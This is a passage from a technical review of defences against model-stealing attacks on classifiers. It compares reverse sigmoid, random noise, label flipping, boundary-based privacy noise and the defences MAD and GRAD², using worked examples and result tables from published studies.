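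How much a vector changes depends on the model's confidence and the number of classes. The same β and γ change the uncertain vector (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) by only 0.12, but they change a ten-class vector with 0.99 on one class and the rest spread evenly by 1.36. In the ten-class vector, they add about 0.21 to each of the nine near-zero probabilities. Rescaling then shrinks all ten values so that they sum to 1, which leaves the top class at 0.31 and the others at 0.077 each.

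Lee and colleagues set out to preserve the top label, but their formula does not enforce this. Before rescaling, a class with a clean probability close to zero can rise to almost β/2, which is 0.35 here, while a leading class at 0.30 rises only to 0.33. So when the model spreads its probability over several classes, a class it gave almost no probability can overtake the leader.

### The six-dataset test

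Lee and colleagues tested the method on five image datasets and on IMDB, a set of film reviews to be classified as positive or negative. The copier knew the served model's architecture and sent 19,200 queries taken from the same dataset that the provider had used, which gave it an advantage over a Knockoff Nets copier. For each dataset, the researchers looked for the β and γ that disturbed the vectors least while lowering the copy's score by at least 20%. Because the search required that drop, the more informative results are how much further the copy's score fell and what the provider gave up.

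In the table, agreement is the copy's fidelity to the undefended served model.

| Dataset | Classes | Served accuracy, before → after | Served labels unchanged | Copy's agreement, before → after | Defended copy's accuracy | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.93 → 0.68 | 0.68 | 3.27 |
| FashionMNIST | 10 | 0.87 → 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.95 → 0.70 | 0.66 | 1.72 |
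| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.75 → 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.82 → 0.40 | 0.36 | 1.26 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.43 → 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.48 → 0.02 | 0.02 | 2.30 |
| STL-10 (photographs) | 10 | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.62 → 0.37 | 0.31 | 2.20 |
| IMDB | 2 | 0.81 → 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.84 → 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.48 |

The served model lost accuracy on only one dataset, CIFAR-10, where it fell by just two points while the copy's accuracy fell to 0.36. On CIFAR-100, the served model's accuracy stayed at 0.43 and the copy's dropped to 0.02, barely better than guessing. The CIFAR-100 result is less impressive than it looks, because the undefended copy was already poor and random noise also reduced its accuracy to 0.02.

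CIFAR-10 is also the dataset where the method was only approximately "accuracy-preserving", changing 15% of the served labels. This fits the weakness in the formula, because a model that is right three times in four probably has many inputs on which no class dominates. On the other five datasets, at least 99% of the labels stayed the same. CIFAR-100 is one of them despite its weak model, so the choice of β and γ must also matter.

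Honest users paid mainly in information. On MNIST, the average change per class was 0.17, which over ten classes makes an L1 distance of about 1.7 out of a possible 2. Since the clean model was almost certain of most digits, a typical top probability must have fallen to around 0.15. (The paper gives 0.48 per class for CIFAR-10, which can't be right, because with ten classes the maximum is 0.2.)

The same figures may explain why the copy does badly even though the labels are intact. A copy that reproduced the altered vectors perfectly would still pick the right digit. But if the right digit has a probability of 0.15 and the others have a little under 0.10 each, a small error in the copy is enough to change its answer.

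Lee and colleagues also compared four CIFAR-10 models of different quality. The best model had 75% accuracy before the defence, and its copy ended 37 points below the defended model. The worst had 24%, and its copy ended one point below. They conclude that the defence works best for the models most worth protecting. The trend makes sense, since reverse sigmoid alters confident answers most. But four models with different architectures are weak evidence, and a copy of a model with 24% accuracy has little accuracy to lose.

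A later comparison by Orekondy and colleagues supports the main result for a copier who trains on whatever the service returns. They tested reverse sigmoid against Knockoff Nets on their own six image tasks. They served better models and used γ between 0.1 and 0.4. Reverse sigmoid lowered the copy's accuracy by at least 20% on every task, but it again required a large change to the vectors. Lowering the MNIST copy's accuracy below 80% meant altering the vectors by an L1 distance of about 1.5.

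### Training on the label alone

A copier who suspects an alteration can train on only the top label of each stored answer, which requires no new queries. Even without being sure that there is a defence, the copier can train one copy on the probabilities and another on the labels, then keep the one that does better on a few hundred hand-labelled pictures.

Training on the top label alone works against any defence that leaves that label unchanged, however it chooses the other values. The provider therefore can't push an informed copier's accuracy below that of a label-only copy. Lee and colleagues accept this, and present reverse sigmoid as a way to force copiers to discard the probabilities and pay for more queries.

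On CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues found that the copy's agreement was 0.40 when the copier ignored the defence and 0.78 when the copier trained on labels instead of the altered probabilities. Three other countermeasures used the altered probabilities and did worse than ignoring the defence. Agreement was 0.10 when the copier built the same reverse-sigmoid layer into the copy, 0.18 when the copier switched to a squared-error loss, and 0.22 when the copier learned to invert the alteration.

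To reach an agreement of 0.78, the copier needed 19,200 queries with labels alone, four times the 4,800 it needed with clean probabilities. On MNIST, a copier with probabilities reached 97% agreement from 300 images, while one with only labels reached 96% from 19,200, or 64 times as many. This second ratio might have been smaller at a lower target, because both copies were close to the ceiling, where each further point takes many more images.

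At the 2018 prices Lee and colleagues cite, $1 to $10 per thousand queries, the fourfold increase in queries on CIFAR-10 raises the bill from $5–$48 to $19–$192. That is unlikely to stop anyone who wants a commercial model. Finding four times as many inputs could be much harder than paying for the queries if the copier needs medical records or photographs of a company's employees.

Probabilities reduce the number of queries needed to copy a model because they show how close an input lies to the boundary between two classes, while a label shows only which side it is on. In the attacks of Tramèr and colleagues, a copier who saw only labels had to find the boundary by trial. One method takes two inputs with different labels and repeatedly tests the point halfway between them. For models with two classes and a straight boundary, this took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as solving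 equations built from the probabilities. Another method needs fewer queries. It trains a rough copy, queries the inputs about which that copy is least certain, and trains again. After 827 queries, the copy matched the original on over 99% of inputs.

For softmax regression, they needed about 26,000 queries on average, about 100 times as many as with probabilities. They also copied small neural networks from labels, using 108,200 queries per model, and the copies matched the originals on 99.16% of test inputs. They thought more queries might improve the match, but were unsure whether copying would then be cheaper than paying for the service.

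A label-only copy can also miss some of the information in the probabilities. In the CIFAR-10 test, Lee and colleagues found that after 19,200 queries the copy's probabilities still differed noticeably from the served model's, although the two mostly agreed on labels. A copier who wants a cheap classifier may not care, but the difference could matter more to one who plans to use the copy to design inputs that fool the original.

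### Where labels are poor teachers

Orekondy and colleagues found that a Knockoff Nets copy of an undefended CIFAR10 classifier, made with 50,000 queries, lost only 0.2 points of accuracy when it was trained on labels instead of probabilities. In many cases, the difference was below one point. But on CUB200, a dataset of 200 bird species, the copy's accuracy fell by 23.4 points, from 65.1% to about 42%.

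One reason is that the same number of queries must cover more classes. Fifty thousand labels average 5,000 per class on CIFAR-10 and 250 per species on CUB200, and the real distribution is bound to be uneven. Few of the query photographs show birds from the dataset, so some species may rarely be the top class. In the training update, a label uses only the top class's row of G, so a species that is never the top class never gets a positive example. A full vector weights all 200 rows, so the copy can learn about a rare species from the many pictures where it ranks third or fourth.

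Similarity between classes makes this worse. Suppose the served model gives three kinds of sparrow the probabilities (0.36, 0.34, 0.30) for one photograph and (0.34, 0.36, 0.30) for another. The two vectors are only 0.04 apart, and the copy can learn from either one that the three species look alike. The corresponding labels, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), are as far apart as two probability vectors can be. A copy trained on labels needs many photographs to learn the resemblance, because each label records a near tie as a certainty.

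The largest loss was on CUB200, not on Caltech256, which has 256 classes of everyday objects. This fits the view that the similarity of the classes matters as well as their number. But the ImageNet photographs used as queries also cover many more of the Caltech256 classes than the CUB200 classes, which could explain part of the difference.

The clearest evidence that training on labels gets around a defence comes from the easier end of this range. Orekondy and colleagues retrained their copies on labels alone for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR10. The copies regained much of their undefended accuracy, and in the best case all of it, against both reverse sigmoid and MAD-argmax, the label-keeping version of the group's own defence. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, repeated the test of reverse sigmoid on the same three datasets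 and on a dataset of 17 kinds of flower, using both Knockoff Nets and Jacobian augmentation. The defence was only marginally better than none once the copier used labels.

None of these tasks has more than 17 classes. For a classifier like the bird model, the CUB200 result suggests that even a copier who discards the probabilities and uses only the labels would lose a good deal of accuracy. But a provider could get the same protection against that copier by returning only the label. Reverse sigmoid still gives honest users some probabilities, although the MNIST evidence suggests these may be close to uniform. Against a copier who uses the probabilities, reverse sigmoid protects the model much better than returning only the label, as the gap between 0.40 and 0.78 on CIFAR-10 shows.

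### Later evidence on label-only copying

Researchers have since shown that labels alone can produce very good copies when the copier has suitable pictures. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers that returned only the top label. Their best served model was 97.1% accurate. Copies that started from ImageNet weights reached 96.5% with 45,000 labels and about 82% with 1,000.

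In those two cases, the queries were the served model's own training images, which a real copier would rarely have. The researchers also used as queries images from CINIC-10, a harder collection of photographs in the same ten categories, and pictures from an image generator. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of ResNet-18 copies of the same served model.

| Source of the queries | 1,000 labels | 10,000 labels | 45,000 labels |
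|---|---|---|---|
| Original training images | 82.6 | 92.1 | 95.4 |
| CINIC-10 | 73.2 | 86.1 | 91.4 |
| Generated images | 66.8 | 70.5 | 73.8 |

The copy ended within six points of the served model when the copier used real photographs of the right kinds of object, but it stayed more than 20 points behind with generated pictures, even at 45,000 labels.

The copy's starting point also made a large difference. With 1,000 of the original images, a smaller network with no earlier training reached only 48%, while the two pretrained networks reached roughly 82%. The smaller network reached 90% with 45,000 images. The networks differ in size as well as training, so pretraining alone doesn't explain the gap, but it probably supplies some of the knowledge about which things look alike that a copier would otherwise get from the probabilities.

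A pretrained copy can be more accurate than the original even when it is trained only on the original's labels. One served model in the study had learned CIFAR-10 from scratch and scored 93.6%, while a pretrained copy trained only on its labels scored 96.7%. This was partly because the copy didn't reproduce most of the served model's mistakes. It gave the same answer on 98% of the inputs that the served model got right, but on only 21% of those the served model got wrong.

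Oliynyk and colleagues did not train matching copies on probabilities, so their figures don't measure what a copier gains from them. They reviewed 44 earlier papers on copying image classifiers, and every paper that compared probabilities with labels found that probabilities produced better copies. A provider that withholds or scrambles the probabilities therefore deprives the copier of useful information, but on a ten-class task with good pictures and a pretrained network, the top label is enough for a nearly complete copy.

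To test whether alterations that keep the top label could protect its model, a provider can train its own copy using only those labels. If that copy is good enough to compete with the service, no alteration that keeps every label will prevent model stealing, and the provider has to let some labels change.

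## Random noise and its cost in accuracy

Adding random noise to the output probabilities is the simplest way to let some labels change. It requires no knowledge of the copy, and it can change the top label, which the methods in the previous section leave intact for the copier to use. But random errors tend to cancel across the thousands of answers a copier collects, while an honest user usually has only one answer to each question and can't average them out.

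### Noise on probabilities, logits and labels

In the basic version that Lee and colleagues tested, the provider adds a separate random number between −β and β to each class's probability, then rescales the vector. Before rescaling, the noise can narrow the gap between two classes by at most 2β. With β = 0.2, it can't change the top label if the top two probabilities differ by more than 0.4. A second version preserves the ranking of all the classes, so the top label never changes.

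Orekondy and colleagues add the noise to the log-odds instead. They convert each probability y to its log-odds, z = ln(y/(1 − y)), and add uniform noise, which they shrink if it exceeds a set size. They then convert the results back to probabilities and rescale them to sum to 1. For example, adding (−0.5, +0.5, 0) to the log-odds of (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) gives about (0.60, 0.30, 0.10).

Label flipping also works for a service that returns no probabilities. The provider returns the clean top label with probability 1 − p, and otherwise picks one of the other K − 1 labels at random. The chance of a flip is the same however confident the model is. For services that return full probability vectors, *Model Privacy* uses a similar method called Random Shuffle, which sometimes returns the clean probabilities in a random order.

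### One draw for the user, thousands for the copier

Suppose the served model has accuracy a. A right answer stays right with probability 1 − p. A wrong answer becomes right only if the provider flips it and happens to pick the correct label from the K − 1 alternatives. The accuracy that honest users get is therefore

a(1 − p) + (1 − a)p/(K − 1).

If a provider flips each predicted label with probability p to a random other class, a model with accuracy a on K classes loses p(aK − 1)/(K − 1) in accuracy. This loss is nearly p for an accurate model with many classes. With ten classes and p = 0.1, a model that is 95% accurate drops to about 85.6%. Almost all of that remaining accuracy comes from correct labels that weren't flipped, since flips that happen to correct a wrong label add less than a tenth of a point. Flipping a near-certain label also changes the probability vector by an L1 distance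 of almost 2, so a provider that promises to keep this distance small can't flip such labels.

Now suppose a copier queries 1,000 cat pictures that the served model would all label "cat". About 900 come back as cat and about 11 under each of the nine other labels. Minimising cross-entropy pulls the copy towards the average of those labels, which is 0.90 for cat and 0.011 for each of the rest, and the copy's top label is still cat. The right label remains the most frequent as long as

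1 − p > p/(K − 1), or equivalently p < (K − 1)/K.

The limit on the share of flipped labels is 0.5 with two classes and 0.9 with ten. If a provider flipped 80% of its labels at random in a ten-class task, the accuracy of a 95% model would fall to about 19%, too low for a paid service. Yet the model would still return "cat" for 20% of cat pictures and each other label for only about 9%, so a copier with enough queries could identify the correct label.

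Training a copy on noisy probabilities can average out some of the noise. If the errors Gᵀ(ỹ − y) in the copy's training updates are independent and average zero, their mean over n comparable examples shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. But if the noise makes some probabilities negative and the provider sets those to zero, tiny probabilities rise on average, and more queries won't remove that bias.

The noise does hinder the copier somewhat, because averaging it out takes data. If each label has probability p = 0.1 of being wrong, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten labels is wrong, and a copier with only one or two examples of each class can't tell which.

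### Repeated queries

If the provider draws fresh noise for every query, a copier can also send the same picture several times. With p = 0.1, the clean label appears in at least two of three answers 97.2% of the time, and in at least three of five 99.1% of the time. If the noise is added to the logits before softmax, the copier can average the log ratio of two returned probabilities, which approaches the difference between the two clean logits as the number of queries grows.

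An honest user could also repeat each query, at three or five times the price. For a copier with plenty of pictures, repeating queries may be a poor use of money, since a new picture also helps average out the noise and teaches the copy something new.

To stop a copier from averaging out the noise by repeating a query, the provider has to fix the noise for each input. It can store earlier answers, or compute the random draw from the input and a secret key, so that the same picture always gets the same answer. The copier can respond by changing a few pixels, which may produce a new draw while hardly changing the model's answer before noise is added. Orekondy and colleagues tested their own defence against repeated queries, with and without random cropping and mirroring, and found that it held up. But that defence calculates its alterations instead of drawing them at random, so the result doesn't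 show how well fixed random noise would do. Fixing the noise for each input also doesn't stop the copier from averaging over different pictures of cats.

### Measured effects on served models and copies

Lee and colleagues' tests on six datasets support the averaging argument in one case but complicate it in others. The table shows the share of labels that match the clean model's, first for the copy of an undefended model, then with each kind of noise. The ranking-preserving noise doesn't change any served labels.

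| Dataset | Copy, no defence | Served answers, uniform noise | Copy, uniform noise | Copy, ranking-preserving noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| STL-10 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| IMDB | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

On MNIST, the noise changed the label honest users received 40% of the time, yet the copy trained on those noisy answers matched the unaltered model on 98% of inputs. On FashionMNIST, changing about the same share of labels ruined the copy. The researchers tuned the noise strength separately for each dataset, as they did with reverse sigmoid, so it can't be compared across rows.

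Bias may explain some of the failed copies. With 100 classes, small positive errors on 99 of them can add up to more than the probability of the right class, leaving the vector nearly flat even when the top label is unchanged. The copier in these tests trained on the whole vector. A copier who used only the top labels might have done much better on CIFAR-100, where 82% of those labels were unchanged. The ranking-preserving noise was just as erratic, nearly halving the CIFAR-10 copy's agreement but leaving the FashionMNIST copy unaffected. Lee and colleagues call its effect unpredictable.

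Orekondy and colleagues compared random logit noise with their own method, MAD, which picks alterations to misdirect the copy's training. To bring the MNIST copy below 80% accuracy, they had to change the probability vectors by an L1 distance of about 1.5 with random noise, against 0.95 with MAD. Bringing a copy below 70% lowered the served model's accuracy by about one point with MAD. For random noise they report "56.4%", which could mean a drop of 56.4 points or a drop to 56.4%. They don't name the dataset, but the one-point drop matches their MNIST result for MAD. If the figure is for MNIST, where the served model started at 99.4%, random noise lowered its accuracy by at least 43 points on either reading.

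Orekondy and colleagues also tested a version of MAD that moved each vector towards a randomly chosen class, and it did poorly. Random noise therefore seems to be inefficient because its direction is random, and not only because of how they generated it.

In *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models*, Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) studied copiers who receive only labels and may send very few queries. Graph neural networks classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. The copier starts with a neural network that is either untrained or trained on unlabelled data. It groups the available nodes by similarity, queries one from the middle of each group, and trains a small classifier on the answers. The researchers repeated the attack on a provider that flipped 10% of its labels. The table gives accuracy in percent after 100 queries.

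| Dataset | Served model before flipping | Copy, no flips | Copy, 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 94.8 | 82.5 | 79.1 |
| CS | 93.9 | 78.4 | 77.9 |
| Physics | 96.0 | 91.2 | 90.0 |
| Photo | 93.0 | 86.8 | 82.5 |
| WikiCS | 72.5 | 65.5 | 62.7 |

The copies lost between 0.5 and 4.3 points of accuracy. By the formula above, flipping would lower the Physics model's accuracy for honest users by more than nine points, to about 86.5%. The copy trained on its answers would then be more accurate than the model itself, at 90.0%.

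The noise reduced accuracy more for cruder attacks. When a copier trained the whole network on randomly chosen queries, the copy's accuracy on Photo fell from 81.2% to 68.1%. The noise also had a larger effect when the copier had fewer queries. With only ten, the best copy's accuracy on Pubmed, another citation network, fell from 67.0% to 57.2%, although there were only three runs and accuracy varied by six or seven points between them. A provider that can enforce a limit of ten queries gets some protection from flipping, but much of the protection comes from the limit itself.

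### Independent noise in theory

*Model Privacy* states the averaging argument mathematically. The provider has a function f* and answers query Xᵢ with f*(Xᵢ) + eᵢ, where eᵢ is the alteration. The copier fits its own function to n such answers. The *necessary stealing sample size* is the smallest n at which the copy's expected error falls to a chosen level. The cost of stealing is that n times the price of a query. *Defence strength* is the cost of stealing divided by the cost of learning equally well from data gathered in the world, in the limit as the chosen error level approaches zero. A defence is "potent" if this ratio is infinite.

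The framework also defines a *privacy level*, the error that remains when the copier uses its best strategy against the hardest function in a given class. In the theorems, the utility loss U is the average squared change to an answer.

One theorem concerns a copier who uses k-nearest neighbours, a method that predicts by averaging the answers to the k most similar queries. For functions of d inputs that change at a limited rate, the privacy levels are of these orders:

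| Defence | Order of the copy's error |
|---|---|
| None | At most n^(−2/d) |
| Independent noise | (U/n)^(2/(d+2)) |
| The same constant added to every answer | U |

Ignoring constant multipliers, with two inputs, U = 0.04 and 10,000 queries, the copy's error is about 0.002 when the defence adds independent noise and 0.04 when it adds a constant. More queries reduce only the first error. No defence with the same utility loss can raise this learner's error above order U. The constant works because it shifts every answer in the same direction, so averaging doesn't remove it. Outside the theorem's setting the defence is fragile, because anyone who knew the true values for a few inputs could estimate the constant and subtract it.

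Against some learners, a provider can add more error to the copy than to the answers its users receive. One defence, Order Disguise, targets a copier who fits polynomials and uses a statistical criterion to choose the degree. It alters the answers to all the queries jointly, so that too high a degree appears to fit and the resulting curve predicts badly. In theory, the ratio of the copy's error to the utility loss can grow without limit, whereas under independent noise the copy's error is typically of order U/n, where U is the utility loss and n is the number of queries. In simulations with a quadratic function and 20 to 500 queries, Order Disguise was the only one of five defences to raise the copy's error above the utility loss.

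A provider that doesn't know the copier's learning method can still correlate the noise, so that the errors in different answers tend to have the same sign. Suppose the correlation between two answers falls as d^(−γ), where d is the distance between them in the sequence and γ is between 0 and 1. The copy's error includes a term that shrinks only as n^(−γ), where n is the number of queries. At γ = 0.2, a hundred times as many queries reduce that term by a factor of 2.5.

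These results rest on strong assumptions. The theorems concern regression, where each answer is a single number, and assume that everyone measures error by its square. They also assume that honest users and the copier draw their queries independently from the same distribution, which is false when a copier sends unrelated photographs to a bird classifier. Order Disguise needs the whole batch of queries before it answers any of them, but most services answer each query as it arrives.

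For classification, *Model Privacy* instead reports an experiment on a model that labels online comments as toxic or normal. The copier used 1,000 to 5,000 comments. Under Random Shuffle, the copier rebuilt a good model about as efficiently as with no defence. The framework's own method, Misleading Shift, finds the most common class among the queries and adds a constant δ to that class's log-probability in every answer. If the class is "normal" and δ = 2, a toxic probability of 0.80 becomes 0.35. Copies trained on these answers put nearly every comment in one class.

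The experiment compared the defences at equal average utility loss, but the same average loss can affect some users more than others. A moderator who relied on the shifted answers would miss many toxic comments. A copier with some hand-labelled comments could notice the shift and correct it by subtracting δ. The experiment did not test this attack.

### Noise near the decision boundary

Random label flips reduce accuracy for honest users mainly because they spoil confident answers. A provider can instead randomise labels only for inputs close to a decision boundary, where the model switches from one label to another. Suppose a two-class model is 95% accurate overall, but 5% of queries fall near the boundary, where it is right only 60% of the time. Flipping a quarter of all labels would lower accuracy by 22.5 percentage points, while flipping a quarter of the labels near the boundary would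 lower it by only 0.25 points.

This is the idea behind the boundary differentially private layer (BDPL), which Zheng, Ye and colleagues proposed in 2019. Differential privacy limits how much more likely an answer can be under one possible truth than under another. If a provider returns the clean label with probability 0.75 inside the zone, the answer "cat" is three times as likely when the clean label is cat as when it is fox. Flipping labels more often brings that ratio closer to 1. Two independent answers of "cat" to the same query would raise it to 9, so here too the provider has to return the same noisy answer whenever an input is repeated.

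This kind of guarantee protects the exact position of the decision boundary, so it is suited to defending against attacks that search for the boundary by trial and error, such as the label-only attacks of Tramèr and colleagues. Answers outside the zone around the boundary stay exact. A copier who wants a good classifier can train on those answers and lose precision mostly where the served model was itself unreliable.

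*Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lin and Liu, 2026) applies near-boundary noise to services that return decisions. Such a service predicts a vector of costs from a customer's data, then returns the lowest-cost option that satisfies a set of linear constraints. Although the customer never sees the predicted costs, an attacker can recover a linear prediction model up to a scale factor from the decisions alone, under certain conditions on the constraints. The attacker fits a model that would make all the observed decisions optimal, queries inputs near that model's boundaries, and repeats.

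The defence randomises the decision only when the predicted costs lie within a chosen radius of a boundary where two decisions cost the same. Close to that boundary, the wrong decision is only slightly worse. Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that the expected regret, the extra predicted cost of the returned decision over the best one, is at most proportional to the radius. They also prove a lower bound on the copier's expected error, and this bound never decreases as the radius grows. The lower bound covers only copiers whose model treats the altered decisions as optimal, so it is not guaranteed to hold for a copier who discounts answers near the boundary.

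Ordinary classification is a special case in which the options are the K labels and the cost of each is minus its score. If the scores were accurate probabilities, regret would equal the expected loss of accuracy. For example, returning a label with probability 0.49 instead of one with probability 0.51 would lower expected accuracy by 0.02. But the regret bound assumes that the scores are a linear function of the input, which softmax probabilities are not, so it doesn't apply directly to the image classifiers in the earlier experiments.

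## Alterations chosen to misdirect the copy's training

Random noise mostly fails because its errors point in all directions and cancel. A provider can instead calculate, for each query, which permitted alteration would most harm a copy in training. The copy's update on one example is Gᵀỹ, a sum of the rows of G weighted by the returned probabilities, so a provider with an estimate of G can predict how each possible answer would change the copy. Orekondy and colleagues built MAD (Maximizing Angular Deviation) on this idea in 2020. In 2022, Mazeika and colleagues introduced GRAD² (Gradient Redirection Adversarial Distillation Defense), which replaces MAD's approximate search with an exact one and gives all the alterations a common direction.

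### How MAD chooses an alteration

MAD tries to turn the copy's update as far as possible from the direction it would have taken with the clean answer. If θ is the angle between Gᵀỹ and Gᵀy, MAD maximises

‖ Gᵀỹ/‖Gᵀỹ‖ − Gᵀy/‖Gᵀy‖ ‖² = 2(1 − cos θ)

over the valid vectors within the budget, where ‖·‖ is ordinary straight-line length. Dividing each update by its length leaves only its direction, so an alteration that merely halves the update scores zero.

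The best vector is hard to find. The objective is zero at the clean vector and rises in every direction from it, so a search that starts there and climbs may stop at a poor peak. Orekondy and colleagues take a shortcut from the theory of convex functions, which reach their maximum over a region like the simplex at one of its corners. MAD's objective isn't convex, so the theory gives no guarantee here. The provider tries all K corners, each of which assigns probability 1 to a single class, and picks the corner y* that turns the update furthest. It then blends the clean vector with y*, using the interpolation weight

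α = min(1, ε/‖y − y*‖₁).

(The pseudocode printed in the paper has "max" instead of "min". That would make α at least 1 and ignore the budget.)

In the three-class example from the first section, the copy's only parameters are its three logits. The served model computes (0.66, 0.24, 0.10) for cat, fox and dog, and the copy currently outputs (0.20, 0.50, 0.30), so the clean update is (0.46, −0.26, −0.20). An answer of "certainly cat" would turn that update by 4°, "certainly dog" by 102° and "certainly fox" by 118°, so MAD picks fox. With a budget of 0.4, α is 0.26 and the provider returns (0.49, 0.44, 0.07), which turns the update by 23°.

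A step of the same size towards dog would have returned (0.51, 0.19, 0.30) and turned the update by 26°. The corner that does the most harm at full strength is therefore not always the best choice when the budget allows only a short step.

MAD-argmax, the version that keeps the top label, searches the corners of a smaller region that contains only vectors with the same top label as the clean one. At each corner, the top class either has all the probability or shares it equally with some set of other classes. If cat is the top label, the corners are (1, 0, 0), (½, ½, 0), (½, 0, ½) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). A K-class model has 2ᴷ⁻¹ corners, which is 512 for ten classes but far too many to try for 200, so a provider with many classes can try only some of them. Blending the clean vector with any of these corners can at most tie another class with the top one.

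### An untrained stand-in for the copy

The provider can't see the copy, so it computes G on a surrogate model. MAD uses an untrained network with random weights. Orekondy and colleagues compared it with surrogates trained to about 25%, 50% and 75% accuracy on three datasets, and the untrained one gave the strongest defence. They suggest that a surrogate with a high loss provides better gradients. The surrogate's architecture mattered less, and a VGG-16 surrogate also protected against copies built as a ResNet-34 or a DenseNet.

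To measure how far MAD turns a real network's updates, *Prediction Poisoning* trains a copy of a CIFAR10 classifier on one picture at a time and gives the provider the copy's exact parameters. The table shows the average angle.

| L1 budget | Average turn |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.6° |
| 0.1 | 4.4° |
| 0.5 | 15.9° |
| 1.0 | 24.9° |
| 2.0 | 114.7° |

An update turned 25° from the clean direction still makes 91% as much progress in that direction as an equally long update that isn't turned. The average update turned more than 90° only at a budget of 2, which lets the provider return any answer. That was also the only budget at which the copy's test loss rose. When the provider had to rely on its surrogate, the average turn at that budget fell to 76.5°.

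At budgets that leave the served model usable, MAD slows the copy's training and changes its direction without reversing it. The slowdown alone would not stop a copier who trains for long enough. But the copy is trained to reproduce the altered vectors, and if it does so well, it will also learn their wrong labels and near ties.

### What MAD did to copies

Orekondy and colleagues gave each copier 50,000 queries. On MNIST, MAD lowered the accuracy of a Knockoff Nets copy from 99.1% to 69.8%, while the served model lost less than one point. With the same loss in the served model's accuracy, it lowered the accuracy of a copy made with a variant of Jacobian augmentation from 87.3% to 35.7%. On CUB200, the Knockoff Nets copy's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 41.9%, and the served model lost two points.

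They also estimate that the defence makes a copier need 10 to 100 times as many queries to reach the same accuracy. At 50 cents per thousand, this would raise the cost of a 50,000-query attack from $25 to between $250 and $2,500, which a company wanting a commercial model could still afford. They claim in the abstract that MAD multiplies the copy's error by up to 85. Since an error rate can't exceed 100%, this is possible only if the copy's error without the defence is about 1% or less. Among the undefended copies, only the MNIST one, at 0.9%, has an error that low.

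At that setting on CUB200, MAD was no more effective than withholding the probabilities against a copier who trains on whatever comes back. Returning only the label would have limited the same copy to about 41.7% accuracy, without reducing the served model's accuracy, though MAD still gives honest users a full vector of probabilities. On the simpler datasets, MAD protects better than label-only answers, because bare labels barely hinder a copier there.

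To test whether G matters, Orekondy and colleagues replaced it with the identity matrix, so that MAD maximised the angle between the two probability vectors themselves. This moves probability towards the class to which the served model gives the lowest probability. This version worked slightly better than moving probability towards a random class but clearly worse than the original MAD, so even gradients from an untrained network helped the provider choose an alteration.

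Copiers gained little by changing the architecture or switching to the optimisers Adam and Adagrad. Training on the labels alone worked best, as it did against MAD-argmax. Even then, the copy of the CIFAR10 classifier was 9 points less accurate than a copy made without the defence, because MAD had changed some of the labels too.

Those changes probably affect the copier more than honest users. The CIFAR10 copier queried with photographs from CIFAR100, whose categories the served model had not learned. A model tends to give less confident predictions for such pictures, so their margins are smaller and the same budget flips more of their labels. An honest user who sends clear pictures of the ten classes gets more confident answers and fewer flipped labels. Defences that try to recognise a copier's queries, such as Adaptive Misinformation, rely on the same difference in confidence.

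### Gradient redirection

Mazeika and colleagues changed the aim from turning the update away from its clean direction to pushing it towards a direction the provider has chosen. Call that target direction z, a list with one number for each parameter of the copy. The provider looks for the altered vector that maximises the inner product

⟨Gᵀỹ, z⟩ = Σₖ ỹₖcₖ, where c = Gz,

among the valid vectors within the budget. The number cₖ is the value of class k to the provider. It measures how far each unit of probability served for that class pushes the copy along z. The objective and all the conditions are linear, so this is a linear program, and it has an exact solution that takes little more than sorting the values.

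The provider adds ε/2 to the most valuable class, or as much as it takes to reach 1. It removes the same amount from the other classes, starting with the least valuable and moving to the next only when that one is empty. Suppose the clean vector for cat, fox and dog is (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) and the values are (0.5, −1, 2). With ε = 0.4, dog gains 0.20 and fox loses all of its 0.20, which gives

(0.70, 0, 0.30).

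The weighted sum rises from 0.35 to 0.95 and the top label is still cat. With ε = 1.0, dog gains 0.50. Fox can supply only 0.20 of that, so cat has to supply 0.30, and the provider returns

(0.40, 0, 0.60).

The sum is now 1.40, but the top label has changed to dog, which happens once ε exceeds 0.8. The clean margin is 0.50, so a provider that wanted to change the label could have done so with a budget just above 0.5.

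No permitted vector does better than the greedy solution. Each unit of probability moved uses two units of budget, whichever classes lose and gain it. The provider gains the value of the class that receives it minus the value of the class that gives it up. If a solution adds probability to any class other than the most valuable one, the provider can improve it by adding that probability to the most valuable class instead, using no more budget. If it takes probability from one class while a less valuable class still has some, the provider can improve it by taking from the less valuable class instead. Apart from ties, only the greedy solution cannot be improved in either way. Mazeika and colleagues prove this by induction and note that the problem resembles the fractional knapsack problem, in which one fills a bag of limited size with the goods worth most per unit.

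Within the same budget, MAD also raises a single class by ε/2, but it takes the probability from all the other classes in proportion to their original probabilities. A MAD step towards dog would return (0.54, 0.16, 0.30) instead of (0.70, 0, 0.30), for a weighted sum of only 0.72. When Mazeika and colleagues pointed z directly away from the clean update, their method outperformed MAD even on the angle, which is MAD's own measure.

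The exact solution has drawbacks for honest users. It assigns zero probability to some classes that had a nonzero probability in the served model's clean output. If the picture in the example is a fox, which has a probability of 0.2 in the clean vector, the log loss is infinite. When the top label changes, the new label is the class that helps the defence most, which may not be the second most likely class. In the ε = 1.0 example, the provider replaces a label that is right 70% of the time with one that is right 10% of the time. The exact zeros also give the copier a clue that the output was altered, since softmax never produces a true zero. The provider could hide them by leaving a tiny probability on every class.

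### Making it fast enough to serve

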